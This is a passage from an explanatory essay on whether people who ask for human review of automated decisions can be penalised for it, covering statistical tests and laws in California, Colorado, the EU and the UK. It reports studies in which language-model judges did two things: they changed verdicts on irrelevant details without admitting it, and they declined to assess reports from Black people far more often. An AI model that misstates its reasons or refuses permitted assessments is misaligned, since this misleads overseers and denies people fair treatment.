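That does not prove that the fraud model uses it. The agency may also need some of the clues. Claimants with a relative registered at their address may ask for reviews more often because the software wrongly flags them more often. The number of registered adults would then help to predict requests, but the agency can hardly assess housing benefit without knowing who lives in the home.

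Poor guesses are only weak reassurance, because a better model might succeed where the first one failed. The result across all files can also be near chance even if a note makes the request obvious in a few hundred of them.

#### Investigating a random sample

Neither test can show whether people who ask are actually more likely to commit fraud. To find out, the agency needs to investigate random samples from both groups equally carefully, preferably with investigators who don't know the model's scores. In the example above, thorough checks on 500 people from each group should find about 45 frauds in each. The agency would have expected 45 among those who asked and 15 among those who didn't, based on its existing records.

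The comparison would still miss fraud that thorough checks cannot find, which matters if people who avoid reviews are better at hiding it. It also cannot show how the existing model treats requests. An agency might learn that requests do not help predict fraud, yet keep using a model that penalises people for making them.

Random investigations are intrusive, and most people investigated have done nothing wrong. They are also of little use for detecting something very rare. In the earlier airport example, about one in 2,000 passengers who declined the face scan was an impostor, so a random sample of 500 of them would probably contain none.

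#### Asking for reasons

It would be easier to read the reasons that the reviewer or model gives, but they are unreliable evidence of what influenced the decision. The federal judges left sympathy out of their stated reasons. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that language models do much the same. When researchers added irrelevant details, such as a text's source or date, models comparing texts often changed their verdicts without acknowledging those details. Cues about ethnicity had little effect on the verdicts.

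### Language models told to ignore something

An agency that uses a language model to screen files can instruct it to disregard any request for review. The experiments below tested whether models can disregard other things, with mixed results. None of them used a review request.

Christian and Mazor asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the case did not reveal race or gender. The table shows the average distance between the two answers in logits, a logarithmic measure of odds. A model that perfectly followed an instruction to ignore race and gender would score zero.

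| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

A distance of 3.85 means that the details typically changed the odds of a "yes" by a factor of about 47. This need not change the decision, for example if a model that was already 99 percent sure of "yes" became surer. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from what the model would have said without the information. Asking the model to imagine not knowing the information moved them furthest. When GPT-4.1 decided on a scholarship, it favoured men without that instruction and women with it.

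The models came much closer to their blind answers when the researchers showed them what a copy without the information had decided. This is a reason to hide a request from a model instead of telling the model to ignore it.

Christian and Mazor also had the models take sides in 60 disputes between the user and someone else. GPT-4.1 favoured the user by 9.3 logits on average. When it was instructed not to, it overcorrected and favoured the other side by 5.9. A screening model told not to penalise requests might likewise start to reward them.

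#### Showing a model an earlier judgment

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied a situation closer to that of a reviewer who sees the original fraud flag. Eight language models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also called the text a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the models gave lower scores in this condition, with drops ranging from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

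The researchers then warned GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score. On the one text they tested, the warning did not help. The drop was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Telling the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63.

The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 checked whether business messages complied with the rules. For 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label as if it were an earlier decision. The wrong label cut the model's accuracy from 76 to 68 percent. With the warning, accuracy was 74 percent whether or not the model saw the label.

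They also tested GPT-4.1 on 222 messages that an older system had actually misclassified. The model corrected 22 percent of these when it did not see the old label and 11 percent when it did. With the warning, it corrected 30 percent without the label and 23 percent with it. The warning helped, but the model still corrected more errors when it did not see the label. A second model that rechecks fraud flags may likewise repeat the first model's mistakes because it sees the flags.

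#### Models that ignore something without being told

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that the federal judges had decided. When the precedent supported conviction, it upheld the conviction in all 25 runs with a sympathetic defendant and in 24 of 25 with an unsympathetic one, though it had no instruction to disregard sympathy. The 25 runs measure one model's consistency and are not comparable to 25 independent judges. Still, GPT-4o followed the law more closely than the judges did on this point.

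Results differ for other models and other irrelevant facts. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested whether the court in which a case was heard affected the outcome. It did for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-4.1 leaned in the opposite direction to the others. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews similar studies and concludes that how far a model follows a misleading signal depends on the task and the form of the signal. In one of those studies, models often ignored a wrong reference answer. Most of the evidence about instructions comes from GPT-4.1, which is now old. An agency would have to test the model it uses on its own kind of files.

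It should also check what else the model ignores. Developers train language models not to let race or gender influence their answers. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) examined how models treat information from people whose race or gender the prompt mentions. In the most extreme case, models declined to assess a report 46 percent of the time when the person making it was Black and 9 percent when the person was white. When they did assess it, they gave slightly more weight to the Black person's report. The models seem to have avoided judging the person by discarding what the person told them. A screening model that treated review requests this way might disregard both the claimant's request and the lease she sent to support it.

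## Which laws forbid penalising people who use these rights?

Telling a decision-maker to ignore a review request, or deleting the fields that record it, doesn't reliably stop the request from affecting a later decision. Lawmakers can also ban organisations from penalising people who ask for a review. California has such a ban, Colorado has drafted one, and the EU has one for people who work through platforms such as Uber. Differences in wording could decide a case, because some clauses prohibit deliberately harming someone in response to a request, while others prohibit any harm that results from it.

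### California's privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights over the data businesses hold about them, including the right to see and correct it. Under section 1798.125, a business may not "discriminate against a consumer because the consumer exercised" one of these rights. The section's examples of discrimination include refusing service, charging more and providing lower quality. It also protects employees, job applicants and independent contractors from retaliation.

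The act's examples also include merely suggesting to someone that she will get a worse price or worse service. Some airport officers reportedly made this kind of threat by telling passengers they would be put on a list if they refused a scan, but the act does not cover federal officers.

New regulations under the act apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Before a business collects data for such a decision, it must tell people that they can opt out, how it would then decide their case, and that the law prohibits retaliation, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026). A business can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. It does not have to offer either for some hiring and admissions software that only assesses ability.

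Many people fall outside these rules. Zweifel-Keegan notes that they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue or data on 100,000 consumers or households. They do not cover public benefits agencies, which are not businesses. The rules also cover only software that substantially replaces human judgment. If a company has an employee who understands the output, weighs it with the other evidence and can change the decision, its customers have no right to opt out of the software. They keep their ordinary privacy rights, and the ban on discrimination protects them when they use those rights.

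The act also has an exception that lets a business charge people more for using a right if the difference is reasonably related to what their data is worth to the business. For example, a shop that earns $3 a month from each customer's data could give a $3 discount to customers who share it and charge the full price to those who opt out. Peppet worried that such discounts can make refusing to share data expensive and then make the refusal a warning sign. The exception allows the higher price, but it doesn't permit the shop to treat the refusal as a warning sign.

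A customer who suffers retaliation cannot sue under the act, which allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. The state's attorney general and its privacy agency can seek up to $2,500 for each violation, or $7,500 for an intentional one, before adjustments for inflation.

### SB 947 and predictions about workers

California's governor signed SB 947, a law on automated systems at work, on 30 September 2026, and it becomes operative on 1 July 2027. It forbids retaliation and also restricts employers from acting against a worker because an automated system predicted that she would exercise employment rights.

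A ban that protects people who have "exercised" a right may not help someone who has not used it yet. Suppose a warehouse's software estimates which workers are likely to challenge their productivity scores, and a manager gives those workers fewer shifts. They lose pay because they might use their right to challenge a score, even if they have never used it.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem involving human decision-makers in *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016). A police officer picked up a campaign sign for his bedridden mother, and his superiors demoted him because they wrongly thought he supported the candidate. The Court allowed his claim because the city had acted on the belief that he had engaged in political activity, even though he had not. That ruling concerned a public employer and the First Amendment, but SB 947 deals with predictions directly, so a worker does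 not need to rely on an analogy with *Heffernan*.

The restriction may be easier to apply to software built to predict complaints than to software that does so incidentally. For example, an employer might buy a model that estimates how much of a manager's time each worker will take up. If people who ask for reviews take up more time, the model will give them worse scores without directly predicting who will ask for one. The employer could truthfully say that it had only tried to predict demands on managers' time.

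### Colorado's draft ban

The Colorado act that gives people a right to meaningful human review does not address retaliation. In August 2026 the attorney general's office proposed banning it by regulation. Under Rule 6.8(B) of the Colorado Department of Law's proposed *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a deployer "must not retaliate against a Consumer" for exercising rights to an explanation, correction or review.

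The draft did not define retaliation. It gave detailed examples elsewhere, such as how a landlord might explain a $2,500 security deposit, but none for this ban. A tenant would therefore have had to argue that a slower review or an extra demand for documents counted as retaliation, without a definition or example to rely on.

The attorney general's power to add the ban is also debatable. The Colorado General Assembly told him to adopt rules that clarify and implement the sections on disclosure and consumer rights, and allowed him to do the same for the rest of the act. A supporter could argue that the ban implements the right to review, because that right means little if the deployer may punish people for using it. An opponent could answer that a new prohibition does not clarify anything.

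The attorney general's power to make rules for the whole act, in section 1706(5), does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The drafters probably cited the wrong number, because the act instead gives immediate effect to section 1706(6), which is about joining parties to lawsuits. The mistake does not necessarily invalidate the ban, because the power to make rules on consumer rights took effect immediately and the draft also relied on the 2024 statute.

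Business groups have already made a broader version of the opponent's argument. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions of the October draft went beyond the statute, including the detailed requirements for human review and a duty to name every source of personal data. A court that accepted his reasoning might also doubt that a retaliation ban is valid, since the act contains nothing like it.

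The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November, according to the recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The rules were not yet final in early December. In the adopted version, Rule 6 covers when software has influenced a decision, so citations to "Rule 6.8(B)" may be out of date. Consumers would need to check that the final text contains the ban before relying on it.

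Colorado's AI rules now expressly treat loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, PYMNTS reports in *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A borrower may most want a review when software has decided to send her debt to a collector.

Enforcement would favour organisations that penalise people without realising it. The attorney general must normally give a deployer sixty days to correct a violation he thinks is correctable, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. His department has told businesses that it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", a phrase Crenshaw criticised as too vague to plan around. A manager who punishes someone for complaining could face penalties at once, while a company whose model had learned to mark complainers down without its knowledge would probably get a warning. Neither faces much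 risk for now. Staney reports that a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### Protection for people who dispute a debt

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an older federal law, is more useful to the mortgage borrower. It forbids creditors to discriminate against an applicant because she has, in good faith, exercised a right under the federal consumer credit statutes, such as her right under the Fair Credit Reporting Act to dispute an entry in her credit report. She can sue for her losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and her lawyer's fees.

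Under a Federal Housing Administration rule, disputing a debt can lead a lender to move a borrower's application to manual underwriting. The lender can say that it is responding to the debt missing from her credit score, not to her decision to dispute it. This argument is weakest when a strong applicant loses an automated acceptance only because she disputed the debt. But the lender is following a federal agency's instructions, and manual underwriting is not a refusal, so it is hard to predict whether she would win a legal claim.

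### What European law protects

The General Data Protection Regulation has no clause forbidding organisations from penalising people for using their rights. Article 38 does protect data protection officers, the employees who monitor compliance, from dismissal or penalties for doing their job. Under the preamble, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse it "without detriment". Neither provision covers a claimant who asks for human intervention after a decision.

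She would have to rely on general principles. Article 5 requires organisations to process data fairly and bars them from reusing it in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they collected it. An agency receives her request in order to reconsider her case, so if it later trains a fraud model on that request, she can argue that the new use is incompatible. The agency may reply that detecting fraud is closely related to deciding claims, or that a national law permits the reuse.

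This argument works much better for stored records than for a reviewer's suspicion. The reviewer has to read the request to do the job, so the claimant cannot object to that. The claimant would have to show that counting the request against her was unfair, and the regulation does not settle that question. If she succeeds, Article 82 entitles her to compensation for financial losses and for other harm such as distress.

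The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is far more specific. It covers both employees and self-employed people who find work through digital platforms. A driver can ask the platform to review a decision, such as suspending his account, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Article 22 requires member states to protect him from adverse treatment by the platform and from "any adverse consequences" of complaining to it or going to court. Article 23 bars the platform from terminating his contract because he used his rights under the directive.

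Like SB 947, the directive deals with prediction. Article 7 bars platforms from processing personal data with automated systems to predict whether people will exercise fundamental rights, such as the right to join a union or bargain collectively. The ban covers the prediction itself, not only acting on it, so a driver does not have to show that he lost any work. It is less certain whether asking for a review of a suspension counts as exercising a fundamental right.

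Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A driver in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce it directly against a private platform. National courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and the driver may be able to claim compensation from the state, but both options protect him less well than a statute that binds Uber directly.

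#### The United Kingdom's reform

The United Kingdom had left the European Union when the directive passed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that allow automated decisions more freely, unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions, let them comment on and contest those decisions, and provide human intervention if they ask. Parliament did not add a ban on penalising people who use these safeguards, but ministers can add safeguards by regulation, so they could introduce such a ban without another act.

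Other British laws leave much of the gap open. Employment law protects employees from dismissal for asserting certain statutory rights, but data protection rights are not among them. The Equality Act 2010 forbids penalising somebody for complaining of discrimination. It should therefore protect a worker who asks for a review because he thinks the software is racist, but it would not protect him if he only thought the software had miscounted his deliveries.

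### The polygraph act

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 protects job applicants and employees who refuse one kind of machine assessment, the lie detector test. Many American companies had been giving these tests before the law passed. In 1983, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had found little evidence that they worked for screening applicants.

The act bars most private employers from dismissing, disciplining or refusing to hire someone because she declined a test. It also bars them from requiring, requesting or even suggesting one. This second prohibition probably protects her more than the first, because if employers could ask, some people would refuse and the employer would wonder why. Banning the request leaves no refusals to interpret. In signalling terms, the act pools everyone, since employers can't use a response to the request to distinguish people who would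 have refused from those who would have agreed.

An employee or applicant can sue within three years, and a court can order the employer to hire or reinstate her and pay her lost wages. She cannot sign these rights away in an employment contract.

The act has large exceptions. It does not apply to federal, state or local government employers. Companies that handle controlled drugs and certain security firms may test applicants. Other private employers may ask an employee to take a test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if she had access to the property and they reasonably suspect her. They must first explain their suspicion to her in writing.

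Even then, the employer may not dismiss her for refusing unless he has additional evidence. Her refusal can only support that evidence, as with the defendant's silence in *John Murray*.

A total ban on asking is easier to defend for polygraphs than for most automated decisions. If polygraphs did not work, Congress gave up little useful information by banning such requests, but a benefits agency that stopped using a fairly accurate fraud model would miss frauds it now catches. The polygraph act is also a poor guide to review requests, because an agency necessarily learns who has asked it to reconsider a decision.

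The clauses compare as follows:

| Law | People covered | What brings the protection into play | What the organisation may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy act | Residents, including workers and job applicants | Using a privacy right | Discriminate or retaliate |
| SB 947 | Workers in California | Using employment rights, or a prediction that they will | Retaliate, or act on the prediction |
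| Colorado's August draft | Consumers, including workers and job applicants | Using a right to explanation, correction or review | Retaliate |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit applicants in the US | Using a consumer credit right in good faith | Discriminate |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms, and their representatives | Complaining, suing or using a right in the directive | Treat them adversely, or terminate their contract |
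| Polygraph act | Most private-sector workers and job applicants in the US | Declining a lie detector test | Dismiss, discipline, refuse to hire or otherwise discriminate |

### When nobody meant any harm

A caseworker who opens an inspection out of spite would violate any of these bans that applied to him. It is less clear whether the bans cover a reviewer who honestly believes that innocent people rarely request reviews, or a model that has learned to raise the scores of people who request them.

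Much depends on a law's wording. To retaliate, in ordinary English, is to hit back at someone, and the reviewer can say that she only used the request as evidence. A model has no motives, so a claimant would have to show that the people who built it or chose to use it had one. *Discriminate* fits her case better, because one can treat people differently without hostility. The directive's phrase about adverse consequences fits best, since a consequence need not be intended.

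The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray, who wrote research for the bank's clients, told his supervisor that colleagues were pressing him to slant his reports, and the bank fired him soon afterwards. He sued under a law that forbids employers to "discriminate against an employee" for reporting fraud, and won. An appeal court overturned the verdict because the jury had not been told to look for retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, ruling that Murray had to show that his report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the bank bore him ill will.

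British judges have accepted that people may not know their own reasons for a decision. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), a man who had previously accused the company of racial discrimination applied for a job there and did badly at the interview. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he could win if his earlier complaints had significantly influenced the interviewers, even subconsciously. Under that test, a reviewer's sincere statement that a request for review did not influence the decision would not settle the matter.

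Two years later the same court showed how an organisation can avoid liability. In *Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police v Khan* (2001), a sergeant who was suing his force for discrimination applied for a post elsewhere, and the chief constable refused him a reference. The judges accepted that he did so to protect the force's position in the pending case, and not because the sergeant had sued. An agency could similarly say that it suspended a payment because a review was open, and would have done the same whoever had asked for the review. Even if that were true, the claimant could still be left without rent money for six weeks.

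A reviewer might also defend her inference by proving that it is accurate, though American discrimination law gives some reason to doubt that this should work. In *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer had made women pay about 15 percent more into their pensions than men because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the generalisation but held that the employer could not apply it to individual women, many of whom would not outlive the average man. Lawmakers could apply the same principle to people who ask for reviews, but they have a weaker reason to, since a request is something a person does and may be better evidence about her case than her sex is about her lifespan.

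### Who has to prove what

#### The test for cause

Suppose an agency flags every claim that scores 70 or more, and its model adds 8 points if the claimant has asked for a review before. This raises one claimant's score from 66 to 74 and another's from 75 to 83. Both get a worse score for having asked, but only the first loses her payment as a result.

In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Supreme Court held that workers claiming retaliation under the main US employment discrimination statute must prove that their employer would not have acted if they had not complained. Under a test like this, the first claimant should win and the second should lose. Under the rule in *Murray*, each need only show that her request contributed to the flag. The agency then wins if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have flagged her anyway.

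So both tests lead to the same results if everyone can see the scores, but they differ when only the agency can. The first claimant does not know that she would have scored 66, yet under the stricter test she has to prove it. Under the other test, the agency must produce the score of 75 to defeat the second claimant's case, and it has no score that would defeat the first claimant's.

#### The burden of proof

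The Platform Work Directive can shift the burden of proof to the platform when a driver loses his account or contract. If the driver establishes facts from which a court could presume that this happened because he used his rights, the platform has to prove that it had another reason. California's labour law has a similar rule for some retaliation claims. Since 2024, a court presumes retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected acts, and the employer can try to rebut this presumption.

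In a hypothetical case, a platform deactivates 100 drivers shortly after they ask for reviews, 40 because they asked and 60 for unrelated reasons. If each driver has to prove that he was deactivated for asking, and the timing is his only evidence, each has a 40 percent chance of being right, so all 100 lose and 40 of those results are wrong.

Now suppose that the timing shifts the burden of proof to the platform. The platform has good records of its real reasons in 50 of the 60 unrelated cases, so drivers wrongly win the other 10. It can invent convincing reasons in 15 of the 40 cases where it deactivated drivers for asking, so drivers win the other 25. The total number of wrong results falls from 40 to 25. The improvement depends on the platform's records and on how easily it can invent a reason, so shifting the burden works best where the law also requires the platform to record its reasons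 at the time.

The directive's rule that can require a platform to prove it did not penalise a worker for complaining applies only when the platform ends the worker's contract or does something equivalent. A driver who keeps his account but gets fewer good jobs after complaining can still rely on the ban on adverse treatment, but the directive does not shift the burden of proof to the platform. Small penalties are therefore harder for him to prove than the loss of his contract, and they are also harder to notice.

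#### Seeing what went into the model

A claimant will struggle to show that a model used her request unless she can find out what data it had. Zweifel-Keegan writes that California's new rules let people learn the specific output about them, the parameters that produced it and how the business used it. Colorado's August draft would have required deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, and to identify the personal data behind any inference or score that was one of those reasons.

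If a claim scored 74 against a threshold of 70, a request that added 40 of those points would surely be a principal reason, but one that added 5 might not be, even if the claim would have stayed below the threshold without it. The Colorado General Assembly also exempted trade secrets from disclosure, along with information that would compromise fraud prevention programmes required by law. An agency that did not want to reveal its fraud model's inputs would try that exemption first.

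Crenshaw argues that disclosing even a final score can harm a business, because people could use it to work out how the model operates and cheat it. He wants deployers to disclose the categories of data behind a score instead. His concern is reasonable, but his remedy would not help someone who suspects she was penalised for requesting a review, because a category such as "account history" could include her late payments, her request or both.

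The EU's Court of Justice took a more promising approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the process had used her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the company claimed that the information included trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would decide what she could see.

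A claimant could use that reasoning to ask whether she would have received the same score if she had never requested a review. The agency can check by rescoring her file without the request, provided it also accounts for other traces the request left, such as a new case handler's code. The Platform Work Directive lets courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence it controls, including confidential information, so a driver who sues might obtain the same comparison.

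No one can rerun a human reviewer's decision. An idea in Colorado's new rules could help, although the rules apply it to a different question. According to Staney, they presume that a score influenced a decision if the decision maker saw it. An employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision maker had the time, expertise and authority to reach an independent view, and did so from substantial other information. Crenshaw objected to an earlier version, arguing that a careful reviewer may agree with the software simply because it is right.

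A legislature could similarly presume that a request for review influenced any reviewer who saw it. His objection would then be stronger, since every reviewer sees the request and many of the decisions they uphold are correct. But the agency could rebut the presumption by citing evidence that would have justified the same result for someone who had never requested a review. The agency would have trouble doing this if the reviewer's note on the housing benefit claim said only that a second adult was on the register and did not mention the brother's lease.

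## May repeated or abusive requests be held against someone?

Some laws that protect people who use a right also let organisations turn away people who misuse it. The EU's data protection law, its rules for online platforms and Colorado's draft regulations all contain such an exception. If an exception is too broad, an organisation can call somebody abusive just for using a safeguard more than once.

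### Why an agency might count past requests

Reviewers have limited time, and people who waste it delay everyone else. Suppose a benefits agency receives 90 review requests a week and its reviewers can complete 100, so nobody waits long. Then a few people start sending a combined 30 hopeless requests a week. The backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 200 after ten weeks, so an honest claimant whose rent is due has to wait two weeks before a reviewer gets to their request.

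Some people also gain from requesting a review even when they expect to lose. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require deployers to pause an adverse outcome, where possible, during a human review, and would give them 45 days to finish the review. Under a rule like this, someone fraudulently receiving $900 a month could file a request she knew was baseless, collect about $1,350 more over the 45 days, and then file another.

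Counting past requests is an easy way to spot people who make abusive ones, and the alternative is to read every request from scratch, which an overloaded agency can't do. How common such abuse is remains less clear. Mondaq's *DSAR abuse after Brillen Rottler* reports that many organisations are seeing a rise in strategic, and sometimes plainly abusive, requests for personal data. Requests for human review may be abused less often, because someone whose benefit stays suspended during the review gains nothing from a baseless request.

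### "Manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests

Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets an organisation refuse a "manifestly unfounded or excessive" request, or charge a reasonable fee for it. The article gives repetition as an example of excess. It covers requests under Articles 15 to 22, including requests for human intervention after an automated decision and requests to see one's data. The organisation has to prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If it refuses, it must tell the person within a month why it refused and that she can complain to the regulator or go to court.

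The GDPR has a similar exception for regulators, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that they cannot use it just because someone complains often. In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2025), Austria's data protection authority had refused to deal with a man who had sent it 77 complaints in about 20 months. The Court required the authority to show that he had an abusive intention. It also pointed out that governments must give regulators enough resources to handle complaints. That partly answers the argument about scarce time, since a queue may be long because the agency employs too few reviewers.

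#### The optician's newsletter

In 2023 a man living in Austria, called TC in the court papers, signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, by entering his details on its website. Thirteen days later he asked to see the data it held about him. The company refused within a month and invited him to withdraw the request, according to HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive*. It based its refusal on publicly available information suggesting that he made such requests to many companies solely to obtain compensation. Lawyers call this pattern "GDPR hopping", according to Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU first request for access may be rejected as abusive under GDPR*.

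TC repeated the request and claimed €1,000 for non-financial harm. The company asked a local court in Arnsberg to declare that it owed him nothing, and he counterclaimed. The court referred eight questions to the Court of Justice. TC had never asked the company for anything before, which made it harder to call his first request "excessive". The word suggests that someone has asked too many times, and it was unclear whether his requests to other companies counted.

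The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in March 2026 that repeated requests can be held against someone as evidence of abuse (*Monthly Case Law Digest March 2026*, 2026). Article 12(5) mentions repetition only as an example, so the number of requests does not settle whether one is excessive. The test is whether the person is abusing the right, meaning that they meet its formal conditions but intend something else, such as artificially creating grounds for compensation. A large number of requests to various companies, followed by claims for compensation, may count as evidence of that intention.

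The Court allows organisations to refuse a request as abusive only in exceptional cases, because they normally have a duty to help people use their right of access. They must prove the abusive intention from all the circumstances. Under the formal ruling in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), a person can claim compensation for harm caused by a wrongful refusal, including uncertainty about whether a company has used her data, unless her own conduct was the main cause of the harm. The Court left it to the judge in Arnsberg to decide whether TC had acted abusively.

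The judgment therefore lets an organisation hold somebody's past requests against them only if those requests point to a bad purpose. TC's alleged pattern was to sign up, ask for data and demand money. A claimant who has asked for five reviews and sent tenancy papers each time has also made many requests, but hers suggest that she wants her rent paid. Few organisations will have evidence as good as Brillen Rottler's. McCann FitzGerald's *Blocking Bad-Faith DSARs* calls the case rare because public information revealed what TC was doing. Such information can also be wrong, and a person may never learn that a blog has described her as a serial complainer.

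#### The proposal to widen the exception

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would make it easier to refuse access requests, and would also recast Article 22. It is separate from the law on AI deadlines that passed in July 2026. According to Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union rules that a first data subject access request can be refused as excessive*, the proposal would expressly let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of personal data". It would also lower the standard of proof to a "reasonable" one, on the ground that organisations have no control over abusive conduct. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's insistence on strict proof. In April 2026 the proposal was still before lawmakers, and it was unclear whether they would change it to reflect the judgment.

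The phrase about other purposes could cause trouble for honest people, many of whom want their data for such purposes. In *FT v DW* (2023), a dental patient wanted his records so he could sue over his treatment, and the Court of Justice held that he could have a first copy free without giving a reason. Uber argued that drivers were abusing the right of access because they also wanted evidence about their employment status, but an Amsterdam court rejected that argument in 2021. The benefits claimant would ask for the data behind her fraud flag mainly to get her payments back. Under the proposal, an agency would still have to show abuse, and a court might well find none. But the agency would have a new argument for refusing and a lower standard of proof to meet.

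The change would apply to access requests, not to requests for human review. This distinction may not help a claimant much if she needs to see the data before she can tell the reviewer what is wrong with it.

### Colorado's exception for abusive requests

Under Colorado's August draft, a deployer that declines to act on a request must give its grounds and explain how to appeal. One permitted ground is a "good-faith, documented belief that the request is fraudulent or abusive". The draft does not define *abusive*. It also requires less than the Court of Justice does, since a deployer could rely on a sincere, documented belief that was mistaken.

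It is unclear whether this ground would apply to human review. The rule's heading mentions only requests for personal data and for correction, and the separate rule on human review contains no exception for abuse. But the text under that heading refers to all the consumer rights in the act, including human review. According to Crenshaw, consumer rights had moved to a different rule by October, so the exception may have changed too.

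The August draft offered deployers another way to save reviewers' time by requiring human review only where it was commercially reasonable, judged by seven factors. These include the cost of the review, the harm to the person, the value of looking at the evidence and the availability of qualified reviewers, but not how often the person has asked before. If someone faced a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need such as housing, the draft would presume that a review was reasonable. The deployer could rebut that by proving that a review was impossible or could not change the outcome. A deployer might use this rebuttal to turn away a sixth request that repeats the fifth word for word, without calling the person who sent it abusive.

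### Suspending complaints on online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, goes further than the other two laws. When a platform removes a post or closes an account, the user can complain through an internal system, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. Under Article 23, if someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded complaints, the platform must stop processing that person's complaints for a reasonable period. The same rule applies to reports about other users' posts.

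The platform has to warn the person first and then assess the case individually. It must consider at least these points:

- How many manifestly unfounded complaints the person submitted in a given period.
- What share of the total they made up.
- How serious the misuse and its consequences were.
- What the person intended, if the platform can tell.

The platform must also explain its policy in its terms and conditions, with examples of misuse and the length of the suspension.

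According to the act's preamble, a complaint is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see that it is unfounded without any substantive analysis. A complaint can therefore be rejected without being manifestly unfounded, for example when a moderator has to think for ten minutes about whether a joke counts as harassment.

Under Article 23, a service can temporarily suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but if people frequently file baseless complaints, it only stops processing those complaints. These complainants keep their accounts and can still go to court.

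### Handling a request and judging a person

This suggests a boundary that could apply more widely: an organisation may use past requests to limit how it handles the next one, but not to make its decision about the person. An agency could place a claimant's sixth request behind other people's first ones, but it could not add points to her fraud score for having made the other five. This rule suits the problem of a backlog, which is a shortage of reviewers' time. Raising fraud scores would shorten the queue only by deterring people from making requests.

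The boundary starts to fail when the organisation refuses to review a case, because the original decision then stands. Suppose the software again flags 200 claimants who have each lost three reviews, and 20 of the new flags are wrong. If the agency refuses to review any of the 200 cases, those 20 people lose their benefit because of their earlier requests, even though nobody treated the requests as evidence of fraud.

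A milder limit does less damage than a flat refusal. Suppose a full review takes three hours, so reviewing all 200 requests would take 600. A reviewer could instead spend five minutes checking each request for anything new, which would take about 17 hours in total. If this check selects 60 requests for full review, including 16 of the 20 wrong flags, the agency spends about 197 hours and leaves four innocent people wrongly flagged, far fewer than a flat refusal would.

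#### When the same person does both

The boundary is also hard to keep if the same official decides how to handle the request and then decides the case. She may have just read that the claimant is a "frequent requester", and the mock-jury studies give little reason to think she can disregard that.

The Court of Justice's test makes this worse in one respect. To refuse a request as abusive, an organisation must conclude that the person acted in bad faith, which is a judgment about her honesty. An official who considers this and finds too little proof must then review the case, where the main issue may be whether the claimant is telling the truth about her brother. A limit based only on the number of requests would not require the official to consider the claimant's motives, but it would also block honest people who ask often. Asking only whether the request contains new evidence avoids both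 problems, although it does not help an honest person who has none.

Software can hold repeated requests against someone without anyone noticing. If a system sends repeat requesters to a slower queue, a fraud model can use the delay as a proxy for repeated requests. Colorado's August draft would let a deployer use documents sent with a correction request only to check whether the data are accurate, but it doesn't similarly limit how the deployer may use the fact that someone made the request. Without such a limit, or separate records, a system that both sorts requests and scores people is likely to let the sorting affect the scores.

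#### Whether it should matter that someone was right

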